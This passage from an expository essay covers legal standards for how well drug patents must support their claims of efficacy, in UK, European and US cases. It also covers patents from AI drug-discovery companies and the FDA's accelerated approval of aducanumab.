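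The compound's structure did not make the claim plausible. Dapagliflozin resembles phlorizin, a natural substance known to lower blood glucose, but the judge counted five differences, and small changes in structure can greatly alter a compound's activity. He also found that the patent's references would have led a reader to four papers from the Japanese company Tanabe Seiyaku. Its chemists had found that relatives of phlorizin lost their activity when certain features changed. Dapagliflozin lacked those features, so the papers gave readers a reason to doubt the claim.

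The patent also failed on a separate ground. An earlier Bristol-Myers Squibb application had described a huge class of supposed SGLT2 inhibitors that included dapagliflozin, and one of its examples differed from dapagliflozin by one small chemical group. AstraZeneca did not argue that dapagliflozin was any better than that example. The judge concluded that the choice of dapagliflozin from the class was arbitrary.

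Tappin ruled against AstraZeneca on April 28, 2025, and said he did so with regret because the drug had proved successful. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision on July 16. On July 31 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal (UK Supreme Court case page, *AstraZeneca AB and another v Generics (UK) Limited and others*, 2025).

### The standard from the pregabalin case

Tappin had to apply a standard that the UK Supreme Court had set seven years earlier in *Warner-Lambert v Generics* (2018). That case concerned pregabalin, which Warner-Lambert, part of the Pfizer group, sold as Lyrica. The company already had a patent on the drug for epilepsy and other seizure disorders, and it obtained a second on using the drug to treat pain, with separate claims for inflammatory and neuropathic pain.

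Inflammatory pain follows an injury, when the body releases chemicals that make nerve endings more sensitive. It fades as the injury heals, and drugs such as aspirin relieve it. Neuropathic pain comes from damage to the nervous system and can last for years. It is peripheral if the damage is in the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and central if it is in the brain or spinal cord, as after a stroke. Aspirin and similar drugs were not regarded as effective against either kind of neuropathic pain.

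Warner-Lambert's data came from rats. In the main test, researchers injected an irritant into a rat's paw and timed how long the animal licked or bit the paw. The results supported the claim for inflammatory pain, and the generic companies accepted that they did. The patent also mentioned two established animal tests for peripheral neuropathic pain but gave no results from them.

Warner-Lambert relied on central sensitization, a process in which nerve cells in the spinal cord amplify pain signals from the rest of the body, to connect the two kinds of pain. Scientists already knew that it played a part in both inflammatory and peripheral neuropathic pain. The trial judge thought this was just enough to make it plausible that pregabalin would work for peripheral neuropathic pain. The argument did not extend to central neuropathic pain, which does not start in the peripheral nerves. Because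 the main neuropathic claim covered both peripheral and central neuropathic pain, the whole claim failed, though narrower claims to particular peripheral conditions survived.

The Supreme Court struck down those narrower claims too, by three votes to two. Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, pointed out that the patent did not mention central sensitization and gave no reason to think that pregabalin affected it. He set out the standard in seven points:

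1. It must be plausible that the product works for the condition named in the claim.
2. A bare assertion does not make it plausible, and neither does a mere possibility that the product will work.
3. A patent can make it plausible by giving scientific grounds for thinking the treatment worth trying.
4. The patent need not prove the claim, but a skilled person must see "a reasonable prospect" that it is true.
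5. That prospect must rest on a direct effect on a bodily mechanism specifically involved in the disease. The mechanism can be one that scientists already know or one that the patent demonstrates.
6. Reasoning can take the place of experiments, for example by linking a known property of the drug to the disease.
7. The support must come from the patent, read with common general knowledge. Proof from elsewhere cannot replace it.

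Lord Sumption illustrated the sixth point with a patent on using dasatinib to treat a form of leukemia. The European Patent Office upheld it without experimental data because scientists knew that blocking a particular enzyme treated the disease, and dasatinib resembled a drug that worked that way.

The standard sets no specific probability. Lord Sumption called it "relatively undemanding", and a reasonable prospect seems not to require a better-than-even chance. But a claim with no stated basis fails no matter how likely it is to turn out true.

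Lord Mance and Lord Hodge dissented. Lord Mance argued that judges had invented the plausibility requirement to stop purely speculative claims, so it should be easy to meet. He would have accepted a specific claim that seemed scientifically possible unless a skilled person would have significant doubts about it. Lord Hodge wanted the patent to give some scientific reason for the claim, but not a full preliminary case. If the patent gave some basis for the prediction, he would have let later evidence reinforce it. He also gave weight to how easily a reader could have tested pregabalin.

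Warner-Lambert wanted patent owners to have to give reasons only when readers would otherwise be skeptical. Lord Sumption objected that if nobody knew anything for or against a treatment, the owner would not have to disclose any support for it.

### True claims and supported claims

British courts require a patent application's claim that a drug works to be both true and supported. The claim is supported if the application gave a skilled reader, on the filing date, good enough reason to expect the drug to work. Trials completed years later can establish that the claim is true, but they cannot change what the application contained when it was filed.

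This is because the public grants a patent monopoly in exchange for knowledge. A company that keeps its reasons for thinking an invention will work to itself, or never had any, has not given the public that knowledge. Later data can be used to confirm an effect that the application already made plausible, or to answer a challenger's claim that the invention does not work, but not to supply reasons missing from the application.

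Lord Sumption added a practical argument. Only commercially valuable medicines are worth a lawsuit, and these have always passed clinical trials. Courts therefore don't see the guesses that failed, and can infer very little from a medicine's success about whether the original claim was a reasoned prediction or a lucky guess.

In the dapagliflozin case, the generic companies said that AstraZeneca's argument about selection would have allowed Bristol-Myers Squibb to file 50 applications for 50 compounds from its earlier class and then drop all but the one for dapagliflozin. If only one of the 50 compounds worked, a court that looked only at the remaining application would see a correct prediction but not the other 49 applications.

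Lord Justice Floyd had taken a more lenient view when the Court of Appeal heard the pregabalin case. He thought courts were unlikely to revoke a patent whose prediction proved accurate, even if the prediction rested on "the slimmest of evidence". On this view, applicants can lose a patent under the Supreme Court's standard even though they were right, which gives them a reason to wait for more data while a rival may file first. Lord Sumption replied that Floyd's version reduced plausibility to "little more than a test of good faith".

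The complaint about delay is weak for dapagliflozin. Bristol-Myers Squibb had already made the compound and had a suitable test running. The application lacked a result from that test or a scientific argument, and neither would have required a clinical trial. If the company already had the result, including it would have caused no delay.

The pregabalin ruling is harder to defend. Warner-Lambert had data on a related kind of pain and a known process that might connect the two kinds. Across all three courts, six of the nine judges who ruled on peripheral neuropathic pain found the prediction plausible, but the other three prevailed because they were the majority in the Supreme Court. An applicant in 1996 could hardly have known which view would win, and running the two established animal tests first would have taken time. The standard is easier to justify when courts use it to reject unexplained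 assertions than when they use it to reject incomplete arguments that many experienced judges accept.

The rulings also came late. When AstraZeneca lost its last appeal, dapagliflozin had been authorized in the UK for more than 12 years, and the certificates had less than three years to run. Drug companies probably worry more about not knowing, when they commit money to trials, whether their patents will survive.

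### One molecule in several courts

Apixaban, a blood thinner, shows how much the outcome can depend on the country. In its 438-page patent application, Bristol-Myers Squibb reported that "a number of compounds" had passed a test of their ability to block factor Xa, an enzyme involved in clotting, but did not specify which ones. The pass mark was also far too lenient to identify a useful drug, according to the Court of Appeal's *Sandoz Limited v Bristol-Myers Squibb Holdings Ireland Unlimited Company* (2023).

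The company argued that readers would notice it had made about 3 grams of apixaban, far more than of any other compound in the application, and would infer that apixaban was the most promising. The trial judge, Mr Justice Meade, thought the argument very weak. The company could have had other reasons for making that much, and chemists at Eli Lilly had once made a similarly large amount of a compound that failed.

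Meade accepted that anyone could easily have tested apixaban and would have found it very potent. He still held the patent invalid, because the majority in *Warner-Lambert* had held that encouraging readers to run tests is not enough. The Court of Appeal agreed with him in May 2023. It also held that the *Warner-Lambert* standard applies to patents on new compounds as well as new uses.

Elsewhere in Europe, the same ease of testing helped the company before the Court of Appeal in The Hague, Spain's Supreme Court and the Swiss Federal Patent Court. The Swiss court reasoned that a skilled person could be expected to test all 110 examples in the application and would then discover how potent apixaban was. Lord Justice Arnold, who wrote the English appeal judgments on apixaban and dapagliflozin, objected that this reasoning leaves the public to do experiments that the patent owner either never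 did or kept secret.

The Dutch court also relied on the company's undisputed statement that it had measured apixaban's potency before filing. This shows the company was not guessing, but readers of the application could not see the measurements. Arnold held that applicants should not be able to rely on data they chose to keep secret.

The Norwegian Court of Appeal is the most informative comparison because it applied much the same standard as the English courts and still upheld the patent. It reasoned largely from apixaban's structure, an argument that Meade had rejected on the expert evidence before him. Some of the disagreement between countries therefore comes from the expert evidence each court heard, and would continue even if every court adopted the same rule.

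### Why the Court of Appeal did not follow G 2/21

Unlike Bristol-Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca relied on G 2/21, the European Patent Office's 2023 ruling on later evidence, to ask the English court to abandon the pregabalin standard, at least for its claim to the compound itself. It argued that the ruling had lowered the standard for such claims, so they should be upheld unless a skilled person had a legitimate reason to doubt the effect.

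Earlier decisions bound the Court of Appeal. It could depart from its apixaban ruling only if that ruling clearly conflicted with a settled interpretation by the European Patent Office's boards, and Arnold found none. The board that had referred the insecticide case read G 2/21 in AstraZeneca's favor, but in T 314/20 another board had criticized its reasoning. National courts also disagreed.

Arnold also objected, much as Foss-Solbrekk and colleagues do, to requiring less support for a patent on a compound than for a patent on one use of it. AstraZeneca was relying on that one use, treating diabetes, to justify the whole monopoly.

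He found support in the Swiss apixaban judgment, even though the patent owner had won that case. The Swiss judges had observed that a rule based only on doubt does not keep out speculative applications.

The court held that the dapagliflozin patent would have failed even under the lower standard, because the Tanabe Seiyaku papers gave a skilled reader legitimate reason to doubt that the compound would block SGLT2. The pregabalin case is a better example of how the stricter rule can hurt a patent owner, since the two dissenting justices would have upheld the narrower claims.

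## United States patents on incredible inventions and AI-designed drugs

British courts expect a patent application to give reasons for believing that a drug works, but the United States Patent and Trademark Office presumes that an applicant's statement of an invention's usefulness is true. Its examiners need a reason for doubt before they ask for proof. However, American courts have struck down drug patents that offered only a hypothesis, even when the hypothesis later proved correct.

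### The presumption of truth

An invention must be useful to qualify for an American patent, so it must work. *Patently Impossible* (2011), by the law professor and chemist Sean Seymore, describes how examiners apply this utility requirement. The examiner must presume that the invention does what the applicant says. To reject it, she needs evidence that a skilled person would reasonably doubt the claim. She can draw on journal articles, related technologies, anecdotes or logic, but if she appeals to common knowledge, the applicant can demand her source. She cannot object that the invention works crudely or that the applicant does not know why it works.

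The applicant has to respond only if the examiner finds evidence for doubting that the invention works as claimed. The response must consist of argument, test results or expert statements. The examiner then weighs everything again from the start and decides which side is more likely to be right.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, confirmed this arrangement in *In re Brana* (1995). The patent office had refused a patent on anti-tumor compounds because it thought success in animals with cancer did not create a reasonable expectation of success in people. The court held that treating cancer with chemicals was not "an inherently unbelievable undertaking" and that animal results were enough. Trials in patients cost so much that requiring them before a patent would discourage companies from developing promising drugs. In *In re Cortright* (1999), the same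 court said that treating baldness was not inherently unbelievable either.

Under the American presumption, a claim stands unless someone had reason to doubt it, which resembles the standard European lawyers call ab initio implausibility. The presumption also suits the patent office, which has no laboratory. Stephen Kunin, a former senior official there, explained that applicants can commission tests and hire experts while examiners cannot, so examiners are "really compelled to accept" some of what applicants tell them.

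### Cold fusion and a machine that ran on nothing

An examiner has grounds for doubt if an invention conflicts with accepted science. In *In re Swartz* (2000), the Federal Circuit upheld the Patent Office's refusal to patent a cold fusion device supposed to fuse hydrogen at room temperature. According to standard nuclear physics, hydrogen fusion needs temperatures of millions of degrees. The conflict didn't prove that the device couldn't work, but it shifted the burden to the applicant to show that it could.

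The dispute over Joseph Newman's machine went further, because the government tested it. In 1979 Newman applied to patent an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output than Input". Such a machine could power itself forever, which would violate the laws of thermodynamics. The patent office refused, Newman sued, and the trial court sent the application back for a new examination. The examiner then ordered him to deliver a working model of the 9,000-pound machine to the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory. Newman appealed. In 1986 the Federal Circuit ruled that the bureau could test whether the machine worked but could not take it apart to find out how.

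The bureau's engineers compared the energy going in with the energy coming out and reported that "in no case did the device's efficiency approach 100 percent". The office refused the application again, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 1989, ten years after Newman filed.

The overseer could check this claim directly because one measurement settled it. Nobody had to understand the machine, and Newman didn't have to reveal how it worked. Few claims are this easy to check. Measuring a drug's effect on a slow disease takes years and many patients, and the result is rarely as clear. The law allows the patent office to request a model of any invention, but Seymore reports that it rarely does so except for perpetual motion machines.

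### Why respectable guesses are not enough

An application must also teach a skilled person how to make and use the invention without undue experimentation, a requirement called enablement. Courts judge enablement as of the filing date. It overlaps with the utility requirement, because nobody can teach others to use something that does not work.

An applicant does not need to have made the invention. An application can include prophetic examples, which describe experiments that nobody has performed. A prophetic example may give good instructions, but it is not evidence that following them will produce the promised result.

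In *Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham* (2005), the Federal Circuit ruled that plausibility is not enough to support a medical claim in a patent application. Merck had filed a chain of nine applications on using a known compound to treat prostate cancer, and wanted an early filing date in a priority dispute. The court held that the early applications did not enable the treatment. It reasoned that if plausibility were sufficient, applicants could patent "little more than respectable guesses as to the likelihood of their success", and that when a guess came true, the guesser would be rewarded instead of whoever had shown that the treatment worked.

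Not all practitioners welcomed the decision. Patents4Life's *Guessing Right Is Not Sufficient* (2009) calls it "truly scary" and observes that the treatment must at least have shown promise for the dispute to have got so far. But the court was concerned with the incentive and, like Lord Sumption, gave little weight to a guess's later success.

*Rasmusson* can be reconciled with the presumption of truth. The presumption determines who must produce evidence first, while *Rasmusson* concerns how much evidence is enough once someone has disputed the matter. An examiner with little time may never dispute it, but a competitor who sees a profitable market has a strong reason to.

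### Galantamine and the unfinished animal tests

That is roughly what happened with galantamine, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The Federal Circuit's 2009 opinion, *In re ′318 Patent Infringement Litigation*, is available on FindLaw. Bonnie Davis filed the patent application in January 1986. Researchers already knew that people with Alzheimer's had low levels of acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, and that galantamine blocked an enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down.

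The patent's description was just over one page long and summarized six earlier papers. Two reported hormone changes in anesthetized patients, which suggested to specialists that galantamine reached the brain. The other four reported that the drug altered brain waves in rabbits, improved short-term memory in dogs and reversed drug-induced amnesia in rats. Davis also cited a way of producing Alzheimer's-like deficits in animals, but had no results from giving galantamine to animals with those deficits.

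The examiner objected that the invention was obvious from the memory studies. Davis answered that those animals had normal brains, so the studies had "no relevance to Alzheimer's disease". She argued that predicting success from them would be as baseless as expecting eyeglasses to correct eyesight damaged by diabetes. She added that suitable animal experiments were under way and promised the results within two or three months. The patent office granted the patent in May 1987. The results arrived that July and were encouraging, but nobody sent them to the office.

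The drug company Janssen licensed the patent in 1995, and the FDA approved galantamine in 2001. When generic manufacturers challenged the patent, Janssen could no longer use the memory studies, because Davis had told the patent office they proved nothing, or the later animal results, because they did not exist when the application was filed. It argued instead that a skilled reader could have inferred the drug's use against Alzheimer's from its effects on the brain.

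The court noted that nobody had cited a case in which reasoning alone established a use, although the patent office's manual allows it. In any event, the application did not include the reasoning. Janssen's own expert, who had supervised the animal tests, testified that Davis had "connected the dots", but he called the result a proposal worth checking. Davis herself said she had not been sure that drugs of this kind would ever work. The majority concluded that she had stated a hypothesis and proposed a test of it, which was not enough. One judge dissented because the trial court had never properly asked whether a skilled reader would have found the use credible.

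The decision is consistent with *Rasmusson*, but it exposes a gap between examination and litigation. The examiner never questioned whether the application supported its central claim, so the patent stood for 21 years before a trial court found it invalid on that ground. Davis could have avoided the problem by writing down her reasoning, which might have been enough under the British standard, or by submitting the results in a new application once she had them, though that would have meant a later filing date.

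### Treatments that became believable too late

Seymore argues that the presumption of truth fails the inventors who need it most. An examiner who thinks an invention is incredible checks it against mainstream science. But journals are slow to accept findings that contradict established theory, and examiners are slow to learn that opinion has changed because they are not active researchers and have little time for each application. Seymore calls the resulting delay a credibility lag. An inventor can permanently lose the chance to patent her invention because of it, since her own earlier publication may bar her from filing again once experts accept her findings.

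His clearest example is baldness. In 1940 a court upheld the refusal to patent a paste made with bone marrow, clover oil and alcohol, despite testimonials and a doctor's statement. It reasoned that hair restorers were generally understood to be a fraud on the public. In 1969 another applicant claimed a treatment combining electric current with an ointment containing an extract of jaborandi, a Brazilian shrub. Medical publications had described hair growth from pilocarpine, a compound in its leaves, since the 1890s. The court upheld that refusal too, noting that the field had produced "little of a successful nature". Ten years later the drug company Upjohn patented minoxidil for hair growth, and hundreds of baldness patents followed, some of them for ingredients that examiners had once dismissed.

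Claims to cancer treatments followed a similar course. In *In re Citron* (1963), the applicant claimed a serum made from cancerous tissue and reported a test in rats and humans. The patent office's appeal board demanded "clear and convincing proof", and the court upheld the refusal of the patent. In 1980 a court accepted that treating a specific cancer was believable, but Seymore says that applicants still had to supply data from patients, a requirement that lasted until *Brana*.

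These cases are clearer evidence of poor reasoning than of lost inventions. Seymore is right that the courts focused too much on the reputation of the field and too little on the invention. But he does not establish that the bone marrow paste grew hair or that the serum treated cancer, and most of the baldness cures of 1940 were probably worthless. A low base rate is a good reason for an overseer to ask for stronger evidence, but not to dismiss an invention without looking at the evidence.

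### Would working examples solve the problem?

Seymore would abolish the separate test of whether an invention is believable and rely on enablement alone. An application for an apparently impossible invention should normally include working examples, which are detailed reports of experiments the inventor has performed. A skilled reader could then repeat the experiments, and the examiner could assess technical facts instead of the field's credibility. Seymore cites an applicant who claimed to control aging by changing the isotopes in an organism. The application identified no isotope that affected aging and gave no example, so an examiner could reject it without judging whether science will ever slow aging.

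The proposal works well for an application like that one, which had no working example. *Citron* is a harder case because the applicant provided a working example with human data and still lost, since the office did not believe it. Under Seymore's scheme, the examiner would have to find a technical fault in the experiment, which is better than citing the general hopelessness of cancer treatment. But she would still have to decide whether the reported results showed that the serum worked.

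Seymore accepts that a working example does not guarantee enablement, and that the example must connect the result to the invention. The 1969 baldness application might have failed for lack of that connection. It included statements from a doctor and 21 people who had used the treatment, but the court found nothing to show that the treatment had caused their hair to grow.

An examiner also cannot repeat the experiment. A careful report of a mistaken or invented result may look the same on paper as a report of a real one, so the examiner must still judge the credibility of a truly surprising claim. Experiments also take time. Davis would have had to wait 18 months for her animal results, and a rival could have filed in the meantime. Requiring working examples would probably shorten the lag for inventors who have good data but shut out some who have a good idea and no money to test it.

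### What patents from AI drug companies contain

Companies that use AI to find drugs have revived the argument about testing, because they can generate candidate molecules much faster than anyone can test them. These companies avoid most of the legal difficulty in the galantamine case. Davis claimed a new use for a known drug, so the use was the only new thing in her claim, whereas a company that claims a new molecule needs only one acceptable use for it. Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke University, writes in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* that a narrow claim to a molecule is safe from challenges to its disclosure if chemists can make the molecule and the application suggests some use.

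Courts are stricter about breadth. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that blocked a protein involved in regulating cholesterol, but claimed every antibody that did so, potentially millions. The Supreme Court held the claims invalid because finding the others would take painstaking experiments. The ruling restricts broad claims based on a few examples, but it does little to stop a company from filing narrow claims on many untested molecules.

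Janet Freilich and Rai looked for evidence of testing in *What patents on AI-derived drugs reveal*, published in the journal Science in 2025. According to Duke Law's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025), they examined patents from 116 companies that built their business on AI drug discovery. They found 77 patents on compounds and matched each with a randomly chosen compound patent from a company outside the AI group. The pairs had the same law firm and the same official category of company size, and their priority dates fell within two years of each other. Rose Hughes gives the results in IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?*, a critical response to the study:

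| Evidence in the patent | AI companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any experiment in animals | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds tested in animals | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Share of disclosed compounds tested in animals | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Any test of how the body absorbs, processes or tolerates the drug | 12% | 26% |
| A specific formulation of the drug | 1% | 14% |

Freilich and Rai worry that such patents could keep useful molecules from being developed. Other companies would avoid a patented molecule, while the patent's owner might not have enough evidence to persuade a larger company to license and develop it. Freilich and Rai suggest a higher standard for granting patents, along with more disclosure of computational methods and results.

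Hughes replied that they had misunderstood how drug patents work. Patent law does not require animal data, and more than half of the ordinary companies' patents had none either. A test on human cells, or even a computer prediction, may be more persuasive than a test in mice that lack important features of the human disease. Small companies filed early to attract investors long before AI. A prospective licensee will ask to see all the data, not just what is in the patent. A company may also have good reason to leave out results on toxicity or formulation, because it can use them in later patents.

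Much of this is convincing. The study measured what companies put in their patents, which may be less than what they knew. Freilich and Rai acknowledged that they had not shown that AI companies file earlier, and that the matched companies might have used AI without saying so. They matched companies by an official size category, so the AI companies could still have been younger or had less money for animal work. The figures show a difference in disclosure, but AI is only one possible reason for it.

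Hughes is less persuasive on incentives. She argues that AI companies have no interest in patenting random lists of molecules, because developing a drug is so expensive. But most of that expense comes after the patent application, so it does not deter a company from filing now and choosing later which molecules to develop. The 20-year patent term is a deterrent because it begins at filing, so a company that files too early on a molecule it plans to sell loses valuable years of protection. It loses very little, however, by filing early on a molecule it only wants to keep in reserve.

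Newer work by Freilich and Rai is inconclusive. The conference abstract *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs* reports a preliminary finding that the average AI-generated drug is no more novel than the drugs it was compared with. The abstract of *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* (2026) says that the patents show evidence of scientific progress but raise new legal problems.

AI may also make it easier to write a convincing application around an untested idea. Researchers had AI tools draft patent descriptions of existing and hypothetical technologies. Victoria Fang, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the drafts were often good enough for examiners' current scrutiny, even if they fell short of scientific standards. Prophetic examples are an obvious place for such text because they aren't expected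 to report real experiments.

Rai points out that a chemical structure that is published but never patented can prevent a later patent on that chemical, even if no one has made it or knows what it does. A company could therefore publish enormous lists of AI-generated molecules and deprive careful researchers of patents on the few that work. In 2024 the patent office asked for public comment on whether AI-generated disclosures that no human had reviewed should be presumed to work, as disclosures usually are.

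### Computer predictions as evidence

In silico data come from computer prediction or simulation instead of laboratory experiments. Hughes says patent offices judge data by whether they are relevant and persuasive, whatever method produced them. In the United States, an examiner with no reason to doubt a claimed use should therefore accept it if it rests on a computer prediction, just as she would if it had no data at all.

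A court could be more demanding. The Federal Circuit has accepted laboratory results as evidence of a drug's use where they had a "reasonable correlation" with effects in the body. In the case that established this, the applicant had test-tube results for the claimed compound and animal results for a similar one. A prediction would presumably need a comparable connection to real effects. If a court treated it as mere reasoning, the applicant would have the same difficulty as Janssen. In December 2025, the law firm Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) predicted that the first wave of litigation over AI-generated drugs was two or three years away.

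The US patent office's February 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions addresses the separate question of who counts as the inventor. According to Rai, it requires a significant contribution from a person. *Patenting AI Discoveries in Life Sciences* (March 2026) lists the disclosure rules as one of three obstacles to patenting what AI finds in biology and medicine.

European examiners apply the test from G 2/21. For a new molecule, a prediction in the application could be enough if a skilled person had no legitimate reason to doubt it. The applicant could confirm it later in the laboratory. For a new use of a known drug, the prediction itself would have to serve as proof, so it would need to relate closely to the disease.

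How much weight a prediction deserves depends on the model's record. Rai describes a study in which scientists at the drug company AbbVie trained a model on safety data for more than a million compounds, then tested it on 857 drugs that had won approval or failed in trials. It predicted over 70% of the drugs' known unintended effects on the body. An examiner would also need to know how often the model predicts effects that do not exist. This is difficult to measure because more than half of its predictions for the failed drugs concerned effects that nobody had previously reported, which could be discoveries or false alarms.

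An examiner usually has no such record to consult. Rai's team read 135 patents from AI drug companies on molecules and other biological products and found that only four mentioned using AI. The companies advertise their AI to investors, but Rai thinks they leave it out of their patents because they fear losing them. American law requires a human inventor, and a rival could argue that anything an AI system found easily was too obvious to patent.

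Rai would require these companies to show that a skilled person would find the invention reliable. They could do this by reasoning, testing the product, describing a sound method of discovery or some combination. In return, those that described good methods would get protection against challenges over inventorship and obviousness. Rai cites the example of Insilico Medicine, whose AI-designed drug for a lung disease has reached mid-stage trials. Its patent contains laboratory tests but does not describe the AI methods, which the company published separately in a scientific journal. Rai thinks the patent and the article together could meet the higher standard without animal tests. IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025) adds that describing the methods in the patent might have strengthened it in Europe and supported a broader claim, but could also have alerted other patent owners to infringement.

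The American patent office has raised its standard before. In 1999 it announced that it would reject speculative applications on gene fragments, which automated sequencing was producing in large numbers, and the Federal Circuit endorsed this policy in 2005. An examiner could see from the application that an applicant did not know what a gene fragment was for, but she would find it much harder to tell from a two-page description whether a company had trained and tested its model properly. Rai concedes that examiners would need longer to apply the new standard than the current one, which they hardly apply.

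## Accelerated drug approval and the case of aducanumab

Patent applications are judged on what they contained when filed, but the FDA can approve a drug on partial evidence and require the company to supply the rest while patients are already taking it. The agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab this way in 2021, and the company never supplied the missing evidence.

### The ordinary test and the accelerated route

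A company normally needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. A well-controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, usually by assigning patients to the two groups at random. This makes it less likely that an improvement is due to chance, the natural course of the disease, or the hopes of doctors and patients.

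The FDA traditionally wanted at least two such studies. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 approvals have most often been based on one study.

Ideally a study measures how patients feel, function or survive, but this can take many years when a disease progresses slowly. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a scan or blood test, that researchers use in place of those outcomes. In cancer, for example, they can see within months whether tumors shrink, well before they know whether patients live longer.

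The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 to allow approval based on early signs of benefit. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* now lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency considers how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist. It can require the company to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug actually helps patients. If it does not require one, it must publish its reasons.

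The company is in effect claiming both that the drug changes the marker and that changing the marker helps patients. It needs substantial evidence for the first claim, but the FDA can accept much weaker evidence for the second, such as population studies, pharmacology or knowledge of how the disease develops.

The patient group NORD argues in *FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that accelerated approval applies exactly the same standard as traditional approval to a different type of data. This is legally correct, because Congress left the substantial evidence standard unchanged. But a patient who hears that a drug has met the usual standard will probably assume that it has been shown to help. "Reasonably likely" has no numerical threshold, much like the "reasonable prospect" that British courts require of a patent.

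A drug can remove the marker without helping patients. The marker may be a by-product of the disease, so that removing it does not change the course of the disease. The drug may also remove the marker too late to matter, or cause enough other harm to cancel the benefit.

### Two identical trials with different results

People with Alzheimer's disease have plaques in the brain made of a protein called amyloid beta, which can build up decades before symptoms. Many researchers think amyloid damages nerve cells and sets off the rest of the disease. Aducanumab, made by Biogen, is an antibody that binds to clumps of amyloid. Earlier antibodies had failed to help patients, but their trials were a poor test of the theory because the antibodies hadn't cleared the plaques and some participants turned out not to have amyloid.

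*Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) describes Biogen's EMERGE and ENGAGE trials, which had the same design. Patients with early Alzheimer's received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks for 76 weeks.

The main measure was a rating of memory, judgment, personal care and three other areas of daily life. A clinician scores each area from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe), so the total runs from 0 to 18. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points and designed the trials to detect a difference of 0.5.

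The plan included an early futility analysis to check whether the trials still had a realistic chance of success. The analysis pooled data from roughly the first half of the patients and predicted failure, so Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019. Six months later the company announced that the prediction had been wrong. More patients had completed treatment by the time the trials stopped, and with their data included, the high dose had succeeded in EMERGE.

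| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| High dose compared with placebo, in points | 0.39 less decline | 0.03 more decline |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| Relative to the decline on placebo | 22% less | 2% more |
| Amyloid in the brain | Fell | Fell |

A simple average of the two results shows a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. That average is fair only if both trials measured the same thing, and Biogen's researchers think they did not.

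Budd Haeberlein and colleagues attribute the trials' different results to dose. About two-thirds of participants carried the gene variant ApoE ε4, and Biogen had at first given carriers in the high-dose group a lower target dose than non-carriers. In March 2017 it raised the carriers' target from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram. EMERGE had started later than ENGAGE, so more of its patients enrolled after the change and could receive the full dose. The futility analysis had assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials and in early and late patients, and Budd Haeberlein and colleagues say that neither assumption held.

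Some evidence supports the dose explanation. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that ENGAGE patients who received at least 14 high doses showed about the same benefit over placebo as patients in EMERGE. But randomization does not protect this comparison, because patients who complete 14 high doses may be healthier, or may tolerate the drug better, than those who don't. The dose explanation was a good reason to run a third trial, but it was weaker evidence than that trial's result would be.

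### From a failed vote to an approval

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked, with support from a small earlier study. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In a letter to the committee's chair, Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office, attributed the vote largely to the conflict between the two trials (Dunn, 2021, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*).

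Agency staff then turned to accelerated approval, which the committee had not discussed. On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab because it reduced amyloid plaque. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who led the agency's drug center, publicly explained the decision in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. She wrote that the drug had reduced plaque "consistently and very convincingly" in every study that measured it, that the agency expected this to slow patients' decline, and that Biogen would have to run another trial to verify the benefit.

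Strong evidence showed that aducanumab removed plaque, but it was less clear that removing plaque helped patients. Overseers usually rely on a surrogate because nobody yet knows how patients will do. Here the FDA already had clinical results from more than 3,000 people, and it turned to the surrogate after its advisers had found those results unconvincing. In one of the trials, ENGAGE, aducanumab removed plaque but patients did no better, which was evidence against a link between plaque removal and benefit.

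The agency's defenders could answer that too many patients in ENGAGE had received too little of the drug, and that people with Alzheimer's had seen no new treatment since 2003. Ron Petersen of the Mayo Clinic told Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, that approving the drug now and requiring proof soon was the best path. Madhav Thambisetty, who had sat on the committee, called the decision very surprising. Another adviser, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, resigned and called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" (quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project). Cavazzoni strongly disagreed.

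FDA officials also said that conversations with patients and caregivers had influenced them, according to BioCentury's *FDA cites patient, caregiver risk tolerance as factors in Alzheimer's approval* (2021). Many of those patients and caregivers had said they would accept uncertainty about the benefit. Their willingness is a legitimate reason to lower the threshold for approval, but it has no bearing on whether removing plaque helps, which the law requires the agency to find at least reasonably likely.

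Several inquiries followed. In December 2022 the staff of two U.S. House committees criticized the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen and failing to document some of their contacts. In January 2025 the health department's inspector general published a review of 24 drugs with accelerated approval. It raised concerns about three, including aducanumab, and two of the three are now off the market, according to the pharmaceutical software firm IntuitionLabs.

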